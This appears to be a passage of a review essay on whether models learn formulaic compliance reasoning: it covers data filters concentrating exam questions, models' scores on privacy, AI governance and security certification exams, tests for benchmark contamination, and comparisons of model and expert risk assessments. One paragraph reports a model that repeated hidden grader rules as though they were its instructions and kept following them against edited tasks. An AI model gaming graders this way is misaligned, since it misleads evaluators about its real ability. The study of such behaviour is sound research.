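The DCLM classifier, which OLMo 2's developers had used, ranked all 25 MMLU and GSM8K items in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, used to select educational text from FineWeb, also ranked them high, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues' own classifier did not noticeably favour them.

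Suppose a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages by DCLM score. Before filtering, the 25 items are 25 of 100,000 documents, or 0.025%. Filtering leaves 5,000 documents, and all 25 items are among them, so their share is now 0.5%. That is a twentyfold increase. In general:

concentration = share of the items kept ÷ share of all documents kept

If the classifier had kept only half of the items, their concentration would have risen tenfold (0.5 ÷ 0.05). A classifier unaffected by whether a page looked like an exam would keep about 5% of the items, so their share would not change.

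Cuts in real datasets are of a similar size. The standard DCLM dataset keeps the top 10% of documents, which would concentrate the items tenfold if they ranked as high as in the experiment. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a high-quality web mix that keeps the top 7%, which would concentrate them about fourteenfold on the same assumption. A model trained on a fixed number of pages will be trained on many more exam questions, even though the filter creates no new ones, because it removes so much other text.

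The classifiers' own training explains most of the difference. The DCLM classifier was trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from two other kinds of text: instructions and answers written by language models, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A short question with a direct answer and brief reasoning resembles both. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on a language model's ratings of how useful pages would be for teaching in schools, and exam questions with worked solutions are obviously useful for that.

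Godey and colleagues had a language model rate 500,000 pages on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, and trained their classifier on those ratings. None of these criteria favors pages that follow a question with an answer.

As a result, their models did worse than comparable models on standard tests, although a language model that judged samples rated their ordinary prose as better. A developer who wants high test scores therefore has a reason to choose a filter that favours exam-like pages, even without meaning to train on the tests.

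The experiment is small, and the hidden documents were cleaner than real exam dumps, which come with advertisements, menus and arguments in the comments. The hidden documents also didn't include any certification questions. But certification questions have the same form as MMLU's, so the DCLM classifier would probably score a clean page of AIGP questions highly too.

### What filters might do to compliance prose

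Most compliance text is not in question form, and Godey and colleagues did not test any of that text. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Wettig and colleagues, who applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to their corpus and kept the highest-scoring 30 billion of its 200 billion tokens. They then measured the factor by which each category's share changed. A factor of 2 means that the share doubled, and the maximum possible was about 6.7.

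| Category | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Article | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Q&A Forum | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| FAQ | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Education & Jobs | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Finance & Business | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| News (Org.) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product Page | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Legal Notices | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Filtering may therefore change which kinds of compliance text a model is trained on. Both filters increased the share of knowledge articles, which might include NIST documents and neutral explanations of them, and reduced the share of vendors' product pages and company blog posts. A filtered corpus could contain proportionally less marketing than the raw web, but more framework summaries and exam questions.

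This is only a guess from averages. The classifiers score individual pages, and a page about AI governance may score much higher or lower than others in its category. The results for Education & Jobs also show that one popular filter can increase a category's share of the data while another reduces it.

A classifier could favour compliance prose even if it doesn't favour exam questions. Framework documents are usually clear, grammatical and well organised, and these qualities are among Godey and colleagues' criteria. Machine-written pages might score especially well with the DCLM classifier, since it was trained on the output of language models. No published study has tested either possibility.

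Testing them would take little work, because Godey and colleagues' method needs only public classifiers and a sample of web pages. A researcher could add two groups of documents to the sample and compare how a filter ranks them. One group would contain framework documents, vendor whitepapers and certification guides, and the other would contain incident reports and engineers' discussions of particular AI systems. If the filter raised both groups equally, compliance text would keep the same share of the training text about deploying AI. If it kept the whitepapers and discarded the engineers' discussions, the model would be trained on fewer examples of specific advice.

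## Certification exams and the tests for memorised answers

A model that had learned to reason like compliance text would do well on certification exams, but so would one that understood the subject or had seen the questions during training. High scores alone therefore can't establish the second step of the claim, that models learn the pattern of reasoning. Researchers can check for memorised answers in several ways, but they have mostly done so on general tests and programming problems. Two studies look at something closer to advice, but on computer security. None of this work tests advice on AI risk or traces it to compliance text, so the third and fourth steps remain open.

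### Privacy and AI governance exams

Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, tested ten models on four sample exams that they bought from the IAPP in April 2025. The exams were for the AIGP and for certifications in American privacy law (CIPP/US), privacy programme management (CIPM) and privacy technology (CIPT). The models had no reference material and answered each question by choosing one of four options and adding a short explanation. Only the choice counted towards the score.

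| Exam | Questions | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | 99 | 89.0% | 93.9% | 72.7% |
| CIPM | 90 | 85.4% | 92.2% | 57.8% |
| CIPP/US | 90 | 84.6% | 93.3% | 63.3% |
| CIPT | 90 | 84.4% | 92.2% | 66.7% |

Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored lowest on every exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best AIGP score, with six wrong answers out of 99. The IAPP keeps its scoring formula secret, but Witherspoon and colleagues treat about 83% as a certain pass, and nine of the ten models exceeded that on the AIGP exam.

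The paper's conclusion overstates the results. It says that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90% on all four exams, but the paper's table gives DeepSeek-R1 86.7% on CIPP/US, and each of the other two scored exactly 90.0% on at least one exam. The paper also attributes the good scores of Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, to training on governance data, but gives no evidence that the model had such training. All three authors work for a company, Superset Labs, and recommend further use of language models in privacy work.

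A more serious weakness is that Witherspoon and colleagues didn't test for contamination. The IAPP sells its sample exams, so a crawler couldn't just take them from its website, but buyers may have posted copies, and imitation questions are available for free. The researchers suggest that the models did well because their training data contained plenty of legal and regulatory text. They may be right, but nobody checked the training data.

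The prompt told each model that it was a certified privacy professional in a high-stakes exam and should "Choose the BEST answer, even if more than one seems partially correct". That is a fair instruction for an exam, but it directs the model to look for the answer an examiner would want. The scores therefore show that models can find the framework's preferred option when asked for it, but not whether they would recommend the same thing to a wholesaler or notice when it was bad advice.

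The models' scores varied widely by topic. They averaged about 93% on setting up the governance of a privacy programme, 57% on privacy-enhancing techniques, which involve more technical detail, and 46% on new and emerging technologies. We would expect this pattern from a model that had learned general principles better than particulars. However, each topic has only 11 to 14 questions, and the technical ones may just be harder, which we can't check without human scores for comparison.

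The AIGP could also have had the highest average because it is easier than the others. According to the IAPP's *Candidate Handbook*, it is the only one of the four that the American accreditation body ANAB has not accredited, but lack of accreditation alone doesn't make it easier.

All ten models are now over a year old, and the IAPP has since issued a new study guide, effective February 2026. No known published study has tested newer models on the IAPP's exams. They would probably do at least as well, but the best score is already 94%, so a few more correct answers would be little evidence of how a model reaches them.

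### Security certificates

Keppler and colleagues made a harder test from exam questions they gathered from the web. They gave it to 45 models, along with two existing tests of general security knowledge, and used 80% as a typical pass mark for a professional. When a question had several correct options, a model had to choose all of them and no others.

| Subject | Questions | Best score | Models at 80% or above |
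|---|---|---|---|
| General security (CyberMetric) | 80 | 100.0% | 45 |
| General security (MMLU) | 100 | 91.0% | 31 |
| Cisco networking | 200 | 91.5% | 14 |
| Industrial security concepts | 43 | 88.4% | 23 |
| The ISA/IEC 62443 standard | 53 | 81.1% | 1 |
| Fortinet products | 141 | 62.4% | 0 |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on ISA/IEC 62443, answering 43 of 53 questions correctly. Two other models got 41, so the difference could easily be luck. The later Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 39. With so few questions, the rankings are erratic. For example, Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, scored 60.4%, while GPT-5 Mini scored 52.8%. But the overall gap between scores on general knowledge and scores on the standard is much too large to be luck.

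Keppler and colleagues think the gap probably exists because the training data contains little text from formal standards and manufacturers' own documents. If so, models may have learned more from writing about standards than from the standards themselves, and the same could be true of ISO/IEC 42001.

Some results fit this explanation. Many models passed the questions on industrial security concepts but failed those on the formal standard in the same field. On the hardest third of the ISA/IEC 62443 questions, larger open models did hardly better than smaller ones, as one would expect if their training data lacked the necessary text. But Keppler and colleagues defined the hardest third as the questions that most models got wrong, which partly accounts for the low scores there.

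The models did worst on Fortinet's products, even though Fortinet publishes much of its documentation online for free, so paywalls can't be the whole reason for the low scores on product questions. The difficulty may also come from the questions themselves. Many of the hard ones describe a scenario, ask for several options and depend on exact default settings, and a model that finds only two of three correct options gets no credit.

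The exam sites' questions and answers were on public pages, so a model could have learned them without reading the standard. But the low scores suggest that most models had not memorised those pages. Some may have memorised wrong answers, which Keppler and colleagues then corrected.

Researchers could test whether models learned about ISO/IEC 42001 from its full text or from free summaries by writing pairs of questions, one that a summary answers and one that needs the full text. They could write similar pairs about NIST's framework, whose full text is free. If models rely on summaries because the ISO standard is behind a paywall, their scores should drop more from the summary questions to the full-text questions for the ISO standard than for NIST's framework. The comparison would only work if the questions were equally difficult for people who had read both documents.

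### Rewording the question

A person who understands a subject can usually answer a reworded question, but someone who has memorised the original wording may not. Researchers can therefore test a model for memorisation by rewording questions without changing their content and seeing whether its score falls.

The closest test of this kind on real certification material comes from software testing. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) reports results for 60 models on 30 exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, with 1,171 questions in total. The researchers then retested the best models on questions altered using metamorphic relations, which are rules that predict how a change to a question should affect the correct answer. For example, shuffling the options should change the letter of the answer but not its content. Scores fell,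 so even the best models were sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

The most detailed figures are for MMLU. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took 100 questions from six of its subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each, a plain paraphrase and a version that replaced names with indirect references. For example, "*Marbury v. Madison*" might become "the 1803 case in which the Supreme Court first struck down an act of Congress". Six models averaged 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions, which is 7.0 percentage points below the originals. The drop was 19.8 points in both law and ethics.

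If those figures are right, they are worrying for advice on compliance, since law is the nearest of the six subjects. But there are good reasons for caution:

- An indirect reference makes the question harder. A model has to identify the case before it can answer, and may fail at that even if it has memorised nothing.
- Each subject had only about 16 questions, so a loss of 19.8 points is about three questions per model. All six models answered the same questions, and a few badly reworded ones would have hurt them all.
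- The averages don't agree. The figures by model give a loss of 7.0 points, but those by subject give 11.5, although both should describe the same answers.
- DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% that guessing would give. The same model got 92% on the AIGP exam. Reddy and Karmakar attribute its score to an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in collecting or reading its answers seems much more likely.

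GPT-4o wrote the new versions and was the only model that did not lose points on the indirect ones. It may have worded them in a way that suited it. The study supports the modest claim that wording affects scores more than it should, but it gives weaker support for any particular figure for law.

### Changing the order and hiding text

Another test uses the order of the answer options. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and a model that was not trained on the question is unlikely to give the published order the highest probability. If a model does so, the question may have been in its training data.

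Researchers can also hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it. Hiding a wrong option tests memorisation better than hiding the correct answer, because a knowledgeable model could work out the correct answer, while an examiner could have written many different wrong options.

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, checked how well such tests work by creating leaks on purpose. They proceeded as follows:

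1. They chose 600 questions that a model got wrong and found unfamiliar.
2. They trained the model further on 300 of them.
3. They applied each detection method to all 600 and counted how often it correctly picked out the 300.

They scored the methods with F1, which combines the share of leaked questions a method flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect method would score 100%, but a useless one that flagged every question would still score 67% here, because half of the questions had leaked.

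On MMLU questions, the option-order test scored between 79% and 85%, and a test that required the model to write out the options scored between 82% and 88%. A third test, which checked whether the model could still answer when given only the last seven words of each question, scored between 51% and 69%. At best, this was slightly better than flagging every question, and it was often worse.

Even a reliable detector would only show that the model had seen the question before. Models often failed on questions that the option-writing test flagged. Llama 3.1 8B answered 51% of them correctly, and GPT-4o 87%. Hidayat and colleagues also removed every MMLU question that at least one model had answered correctly and appeared to have memorised. This removed 46.6% of the test but left the ranking of the models much the same.

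Reddy and Karmakar flagged far more questions, an average of 72.5% per model. Their method counted a question as memorised if a model could fill in a single missing word. A model can often guess the word from the rest of the sentence, but they assumed that a model that had not seen the question would almost never succeed. Their stricter test, in which a model had to reproduce a hidden wrong option exactly, gave rates between 13% and 21% for five of the six models. Without a comparison on freshly written questions, we cannot tell how many of those exact matches were good guesses.

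Guessing would be a particular problem with governance exams. Hidayat and colleagues got many false alarms on MMLU's Moral Scenarios, whose questions all use the same few options, such as "Wrong, Not wrong". Governance exams also repeat their options, so a model could restore "Conduct a risk assessment" or "Escalate to the governance committee" without having seen that question. A researcher would have to run the test on new questions in the same style and see how much more often the model succeeded on the published ones.

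### Searching the training data and letting models write on

Searching the training corpus is more direct if the corpus is public. Godey and colleagues found MMLU questions in OLMo 2's training data this way. Other direct evidence is available for models with private training data, at least if the developer has released the base model.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a test on four such models. The researchers gave each model five solved examples and a new question from one of 20 standard tests, then let it keep writing after it answered. A base model will usually go on to write more questions in the same format. Some of these were real questions from the test, with their options and correct answers, even though none of that text was in the prompt. One model copied a programming problem, including the misspelling "examble".

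That model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their official solutions, 85% of the elementary science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. This correction is severe because ERNIE could have answered some of those questions without having seen them.

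The figures were much lower for MMLU, the test most like a certification exam. ERNIE wrote out 6.9% of the MMLU questions, and the other three models wrote out 0.5% or less. These are minimum figures, because a model may remember a question without writing it out. The results show that whole test sets can get into a model's training data, but they give no estimate for the AIGP because the researchers did not test any certification exams.

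*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also summarises earlier work by Schaeffer and Räuker that found a kind of error resembling distorted advice. The model Kimi K3.1 worked on computer tasks whose graders applied hidden rules, and in 23% of its attempts it stated such a rule as if it were one of its instructions. When the researchers edited the task to contradict the rule, the model kept applying the rule it remembered instead of following the edited task. The tasks had nothing to do with governance, but researchers could edit governance cases in the same way.

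### Learning a test without seeing its questions

Memorisation is easiest to recognise when a model has seen the exact question. Semantic duplicates are harder to find and can have a wider effect. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second.

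Researchers searched Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for duplicates of two sets of programming problems. They found at least one duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of simple tasks, and of 76% of the harder problems from the competition site CodeForces.

Next they tested the effect of training on such duplicates. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles written as stories, into two halves of 125 items, trained Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half, and tested it on the other. As a control they used TrueDetective, another set of mystery stories.

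| Training material | Score on the unseen half | Score on the control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| Similar text, but no duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |

The model gained 20 to 22 points on questions for which it had seen neither a copy nor a duplicate, but it did no better on the control. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that a model improves on one test, including the parts it has not seen, but not on related tests. Training on similar text without duplicates made almost no difference, so familiarity with the subject was not enough to produce the gain.

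The control is weak evidence, however. Olmo 3 started close to the roughly 24% that guessing would give on TrueDetective, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. Results also varied between tests. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised scores by 7 points on unseen problems and by nearly 12 on the control, which looks like a broader improvement in programming. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, duplicates brought no gain on unseen items, and one version lowered the score by 8.5 points.

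Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. For an MBPP problem, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training items were true duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 items. They trained three base models on 9,500 ordinary examples and 500 duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR puzzles. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen puzzles than the same models trained on clean data, though part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the clean version got worse during training. The rate is realistic only for simple programming tasks, since the Olmo 3 data they searched contained no duplicates of MuSR.

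Standard decontamination, the removal of test questions from training data, missed nearly all of these duplicates. Most methods look for matching strings, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 identical characters, so they miss duplicates that are worded differently. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found. All the methods together removed 11% for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP. A developer can therefore report in good faith that it removed a test from its data and still have trained on much of the test's content.

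### From practice questions to real exams

Nobody has run these experiments with certification exams, so what follows is an analogy. Practice questions for the AIGP probably include many semantic duplicates of real ones, because their writers follow the IAPP's published outline. For example, a writer could easily reverse the official sample question about the purpose of an impact assessment and ask which document should set out an AI system's potential benefits and harms. A model that had learned the answer to one could answer the other. With enough practice questions in its training data, a model might do well on exams it had never seen without getting any better at deciding whether to let an agent release payments.

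The analogy is weaker in two respects. First, Spiesberger and colleagues added their duplicates in a short final stage of training, where the duplicates could make up 5% or more of the examples, whereas practice questions in a web corpus are much more diluted, even after a quality filter has concentrated them. Second, ZebraLogic shows that duplicates don't always help.

Second, for many exam questions it doesn't matter how a model learned the answer. A model can learn what an impact assessment is for from a practice question, just as people learn definitions. Recall is a problem when the answer should depend on the case. One example is the retailer whose refund agent lacked a signed impact assessment, where the answer in practice questions is to halt the launch.

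A test of understanding would change that case. Suppose the company's policy explicitly lets small pilots start before the signature arrives, provided an employee approves every refund. The correct answer is now to launch on those terms, even by the strictest reading of the rules. A model that still chose to halt would be repeating a formula, which its score on the original question would not show. No known published study has tried this with AIGP questions, although it would need only a few dozen altered cases and someone qualified to check the new answers.

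### Whether exam knowledge predicts good advice

Even a model that understands what the exams cover might give poor advice. An exam question states the topic and lists the right answer among the options, but a person asking for advice often does neither.

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on tasks that ranged from recalling facts to designing secure software. The study used the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. The models did well on the lower levels and much worse when they had to evaluate a design or create a secure one. Advising on an AI agent mostly requires those upper-level skills, since the adviser has to judge a particular design and propose a better one. But the task format also changed, from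 multiple-choice questions to whole projects, so some of the decline may come from the longer, more open-ended work.

In *LISAA*, Cohen, Agmon and colleagues (2024) tested how models respond when a user does not mention the security problem. They wrote 100 requests for help, drawing on real posts from sites such as Reddit. In one, a user keeps getting notifications to change an old password and asks how to stop them. In another, a user wants to give a calculator app access to contacts, location and text messages. A response scored 1 if it helped with the unsafe act without a warning, 2 if it helped but added a warning, and 3 if it refused and explained why. They have since extended the study to newer models.

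Across 63 models, average scores ranged from 1.72 to 2.66. Some models with strong results on security knowledge tests ranked low, including GPT-4o (57th), Llama 4 Scout (52nd) and DeepSeek-V3 (47th). Cohen and colleagues infer that knowledge alone isn't enough to make a model safe to rely on. But they did not calculate a correlation between knowledge and advice, and knowledge might still predict the quality of advice fairly well across the other models.

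The choice of requests also affects the scores. Each request was rewritten until three pilot models gave responses of differing quality, so the test excludes requests that all three handled well or badly. That makes the test good at separating models, but the averages don't show how often a model gives unsafe advice in everyday use. Three language models marked the answers. They agreed closely with human markers on a sample, but one came from the same family as Mistral Small 3.2, the top-scoring model.

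Some of the 30 criteria in LISAA's marking scheme are themselves checklist rules. One is to update passwords regularly, although NIST has advised since 2017 against making people change passwords on a schedule without signs that someone has stolen them. A model that followed NIST's advice and explained how to turn off the notifications would get a 1 or a 2, while a model that insisted on a new password would get a 3. Another criterion, avoiding apps that demand dangerous permissions, is sound advice in most cases, but LISAA is still a better measure of whether models notice security issues than of whether their recommendations suit the case.

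Cohen and colleagues also tried adding a short instruction about security awareness to the start of each conversation. The average score rose by 0.48 points on the three-point scale, more than three times the average gain from using a newer version of a model. The instruction was too short to teach the models much about security, so they must already have had a good deal of relevant knowledge they weren't using. An exam question about forged invoices likewise prompts the model to consider fraud. But the wholesaler may only ask how to connect the agent to the bank, and a model that would get the exam question right might give working instructions without a warning.

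## Model-written risk assessments compared with expert judgement

The users in LISAA's test requests did not realise they were taking a risk. A company that asks a model for a risk assessment at least tells it to look for risks, and experts can compare the result with their own judgement. Several research groups have made that comparison, mostly on computer security.

These studies are relevant to the third and fourth steps of the claim, that formulaic reasoning appears in open-ended work and that it makes the work worse. None of the researchers varied a model's training data, so they cannot identify the cause of a weak assessment. Compliance text in the corpus might be the cause, but so might post-training, the documents in the prompt or a model too weak for the task.

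The kind of fault in an assessment also matters. The content may be formulaic, meaning that it would fit almost any system. The assessment may contain factual errors about the system or the rule. It may also be miscalibrated, with scores or probabilities that are consistently too high, too low or too certain. Formulaic content is the most relevant fault here, because a model could be inaccurate and badly calibrated without having learned anything from compliance text.

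### A generated assessment for forestry machines

For *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues had a model write a security risk assessment for a forestry site with drones and self-driving vehicles. They then interviewed twelve safety and security experts about it, eleven of whom worked for the same company.

The model was Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The researchers chose it partly because it could run on their own computers, which kept confidential data in-house. They added retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the model's prompt. The collection held 33 documents, including information about the project and a finished risk assessment from the railway industry. The model's assessment had to follow IEC 62443, the industrial security standard on which most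 models scored poorly in the certification tests.

| What the experts thought | Experts (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Information they expected was missing | 9 |
| Some parts were inaccurate | 8 |
| The threat actors, asset descriptions and attack scenarios were correct | 7 |
| The assessment was useful and relevant overall | 6 |
| Some parts were too generic | 5 |
| The assessment was trustworthy | 0 |

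Parts of the model's assessment were clearly generic. The model listed assets such as "Software Component" and "Hardware Vehicle" but left out what this system does, such as navigating and making decisions automatically. Its attack tree, a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal, covered unauthorised users in general rather than anyone likely to attack a forestry site. The model also matched each threat to a single machine, although the machines are connected and one attack could affect several.

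The model also made factual errors. IEC 62443 assigns primary assets to a system's core functions, but the model mixed functions with physical parts and use cases. Its damage and risk scores looked arbitrary to the experts, and it often didn't explain them. It also failed to name an owner for each asset, which the experts expected.

More of the experts complained about missing or wrong content than about generic content, and some saw an advantage in generic content. One called the listed assets "suitable for almost any system" but added that people may otherwise "miss the obvious things". Ten of the twelve said they would use the tool in their work, and nine liked the idea of having it criticise an assessment a person had already written. A generic list does little harm in that role, because an expert can skip the items that don't apply.

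Gültekin and colleagues think the retrieved documents partly caused the lack of detail, since standards like IEC 62443 apply to many kinds of system. If so, compliance text made the assessment more generic, but through the prompt rather than through training. The experts judged only the version written with those documents, so it is unclear whether the model would have done better or worse without them. A much larger model might also have used the same documents better.

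### Risk scores for a supplier

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) found miscalibration. In the study, 50 people and five models played the part of a security analyst at a medium-sized company that was about to give a business partner access to its systems. They read the partner's answers to 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used set of security practices from the Center for Internet Security. They scored the risk behind each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). Each model did this five times, and the researchers averaged its scores.

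| Who scored | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| Senior staff and specialists (32 people) | 3.87 |
| Other participants (18 people) | 3.12 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 |

The models averaged 1.94 and the people 3.60, a gap of 1.66 points. But they largely agreed on which answers were more worrying, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.81. Both gave their highest score to the answer about the partner's software inventory, which covered only 85% of its software and relied on manual updates. The models averaged about 4.3 on that answer and the people 5.5. The models' scores therefore depended on the facts of the case and were not uniformly low.

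The gap could still change what a company does. If it follows up every answer with a score of 3 or more, it would follow up 17 of the 18 answers using the people's average scores, but only three using the models': the software inventory, the yearly staff training and the yearly review of suppliers. Which list an analyst prefers might depend on how much time they have, but a company that replaced people with models without changing its threshold would drop most of its follow-up questions.

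Pinto and colleagues' data show that the models' risk assessments differ from people's. They conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the partner is fictional, so nobody can check either set of assessments against its real security. The partner's answers are mostly positive compliance text written to reassure, such as "A formal access-granting process is in place." Experienced analysts may discount such answers, as they probably should after seeing vendors' FactSheets. It would be a real weakness if the models took them at face value. Researchers could test this by giving models the same facts once in the partner's words and once in an independent auditor's, and comparing the scores.

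There are other reasons for caution about the human scores. Only 21 of the 50 participants worked in information security, five of them in risk management. The participants' scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points, so a typical participant was further from the group's average than the models were. The paper reports that every model differed significantly from the less senior participants, but its table gives a *p*-value of 0.32 for ChatGPT 5, which is not significant.

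Even so, the models' deviations may matter more because they nearly all go the same way. When a company has ten analysts assessing its suppliers, the strict ones partly make up for the lenient ones, but a single model assessing every supplier is lenient with all of them.

### Simulated experts on AI-assisted cybercrime

A model also gave lower figures than people in a study of AI risk itself. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nine scenarios to estimate how much more damage attackers could do with AI. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, both people and a model provided estimates.

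Nine cybersecurity experts considered test tasks of increasing difficulty, assuming each time that the criminals had an AI able to solve that task and all the easier ones. They estimated how many groups would attack, how often, how likely each step was to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. The simulated experts were five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a description of a different fictional specialist to imitate.

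The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences grow when the estimates are combined:

yearly damage = number of groups × attacks per group × chance of success × damage per attack

If a simulated expert agrees with a human expert on the chance of success but puts each of the three quantities at half the human's figure, the simulated expert's total is an eighth of the human's (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

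The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This is weak evidence that they were right, since all five were the same model given different job descriptions, and a bias in the model would affect all of them. Human experts do disagree about such questions. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot in which human experts differed widely on a much narrower question, how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI's help.

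People became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, which is sensible because nobody has seen such a system in use. The simulated experts showed no such pattern. Too narrow a range can also pull down the average. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with this mean:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose one expert thinks a successful attack will most likely cost its victim $1 million, but could cost anything from $0.1 million to $20 million. The mean is about $4 million. A second expert gives the same lowest and most likely figures but a highest figure of $3 million, and the mean drops to about $1.2 million because losses between $3 million and $20 million are left out.

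The researchers think something like this happened in their scenario of espionage by a highly capable state. The simulated experts gave figures implying that current AI would reduce the total risk, both because they expected AI tools to hinder the attackers and because they had replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones.

As with the supplier scores, there was no true answer to compare the estimates with, and the human experts may have been too pessimistic. They also made mistakes. For example, one gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for criminals without any AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Even so, a company that wants to know how bad things could get should not take close agreement among simulated experts as a sign that the worst cases are unlikely.

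### Judging files against the EU AI Act

Models do not always err on the lenient side. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring, must document how they meet the Act's requirements. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can judge such documents.

Real files of this kind are mostly confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Before writing each one, the model received instructions on whether and how the system should break the article. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

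Six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts from 1 to 5 for probability of compliance, with three people scoring each excerpt. Ten models then scored the excerpts the same way, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, with larger disagreements lowering the result more.

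| Model | Agreement | Average difference from the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 |

A positive difference means the model was more lenient than the people. Five of the ten models were more lenient and five were stricter. The worst, o3 mini, scored 54.2% of the excerpts above the human median and 1.7% below it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts.

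Leniency was not easy to correct. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", its average score moved closer to the human average, but its scores for individual excerpts matched human scores less well. Adding such an instruction may therefore make assessments stricter without making them more accurate.

The good results are limited evidence about the quality of models' advice. The human judges found most of the excerpts plausible, but a model wrote them to illustrate a particular breach, and problems in real documents may be harder to spot. The judges also disagreed moderately with one another, partly because courts had not yet interpreted the Act. More importantly, each prompt gave the model the relevant article and an excerpt containing the relevant facts. A model could match the two well and still write a generic assessment of its own, because it would then have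 to decide which facts to look for. The models wrote a justification for each score, but the published comparison uses only the scores. Experts could check how many of those justifications refer to something specific in the excerpt.

### Looking up the standard

AIReg-Bench gave the models the relevant rule. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis* (Mariyanayagam, 2026) compared two models' answers with and without the rules supplied. For each of 93 information-security risks, the models had to identify the clause that applied, decide whether the organisation's existing measures covered it, and recommend improvements. The clauses came from ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard for security controls, and from guidance on the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive by the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA). An expert had checked the reference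 answers.

| Model and source | Correct clause without retrieval | Correct clause with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, ISO standard | 43.0% | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ISO standard | 86.0% | No significant improvement |
| GPT-5.1, ENISA guidance | 0% | 33.3% |

The errors here were factual, and retrieval reduced them where a model's own knowledge was poor. But two out of three answers on the ENISA guidance were still wrong, so a model with access to the right document may still miss the right clause.

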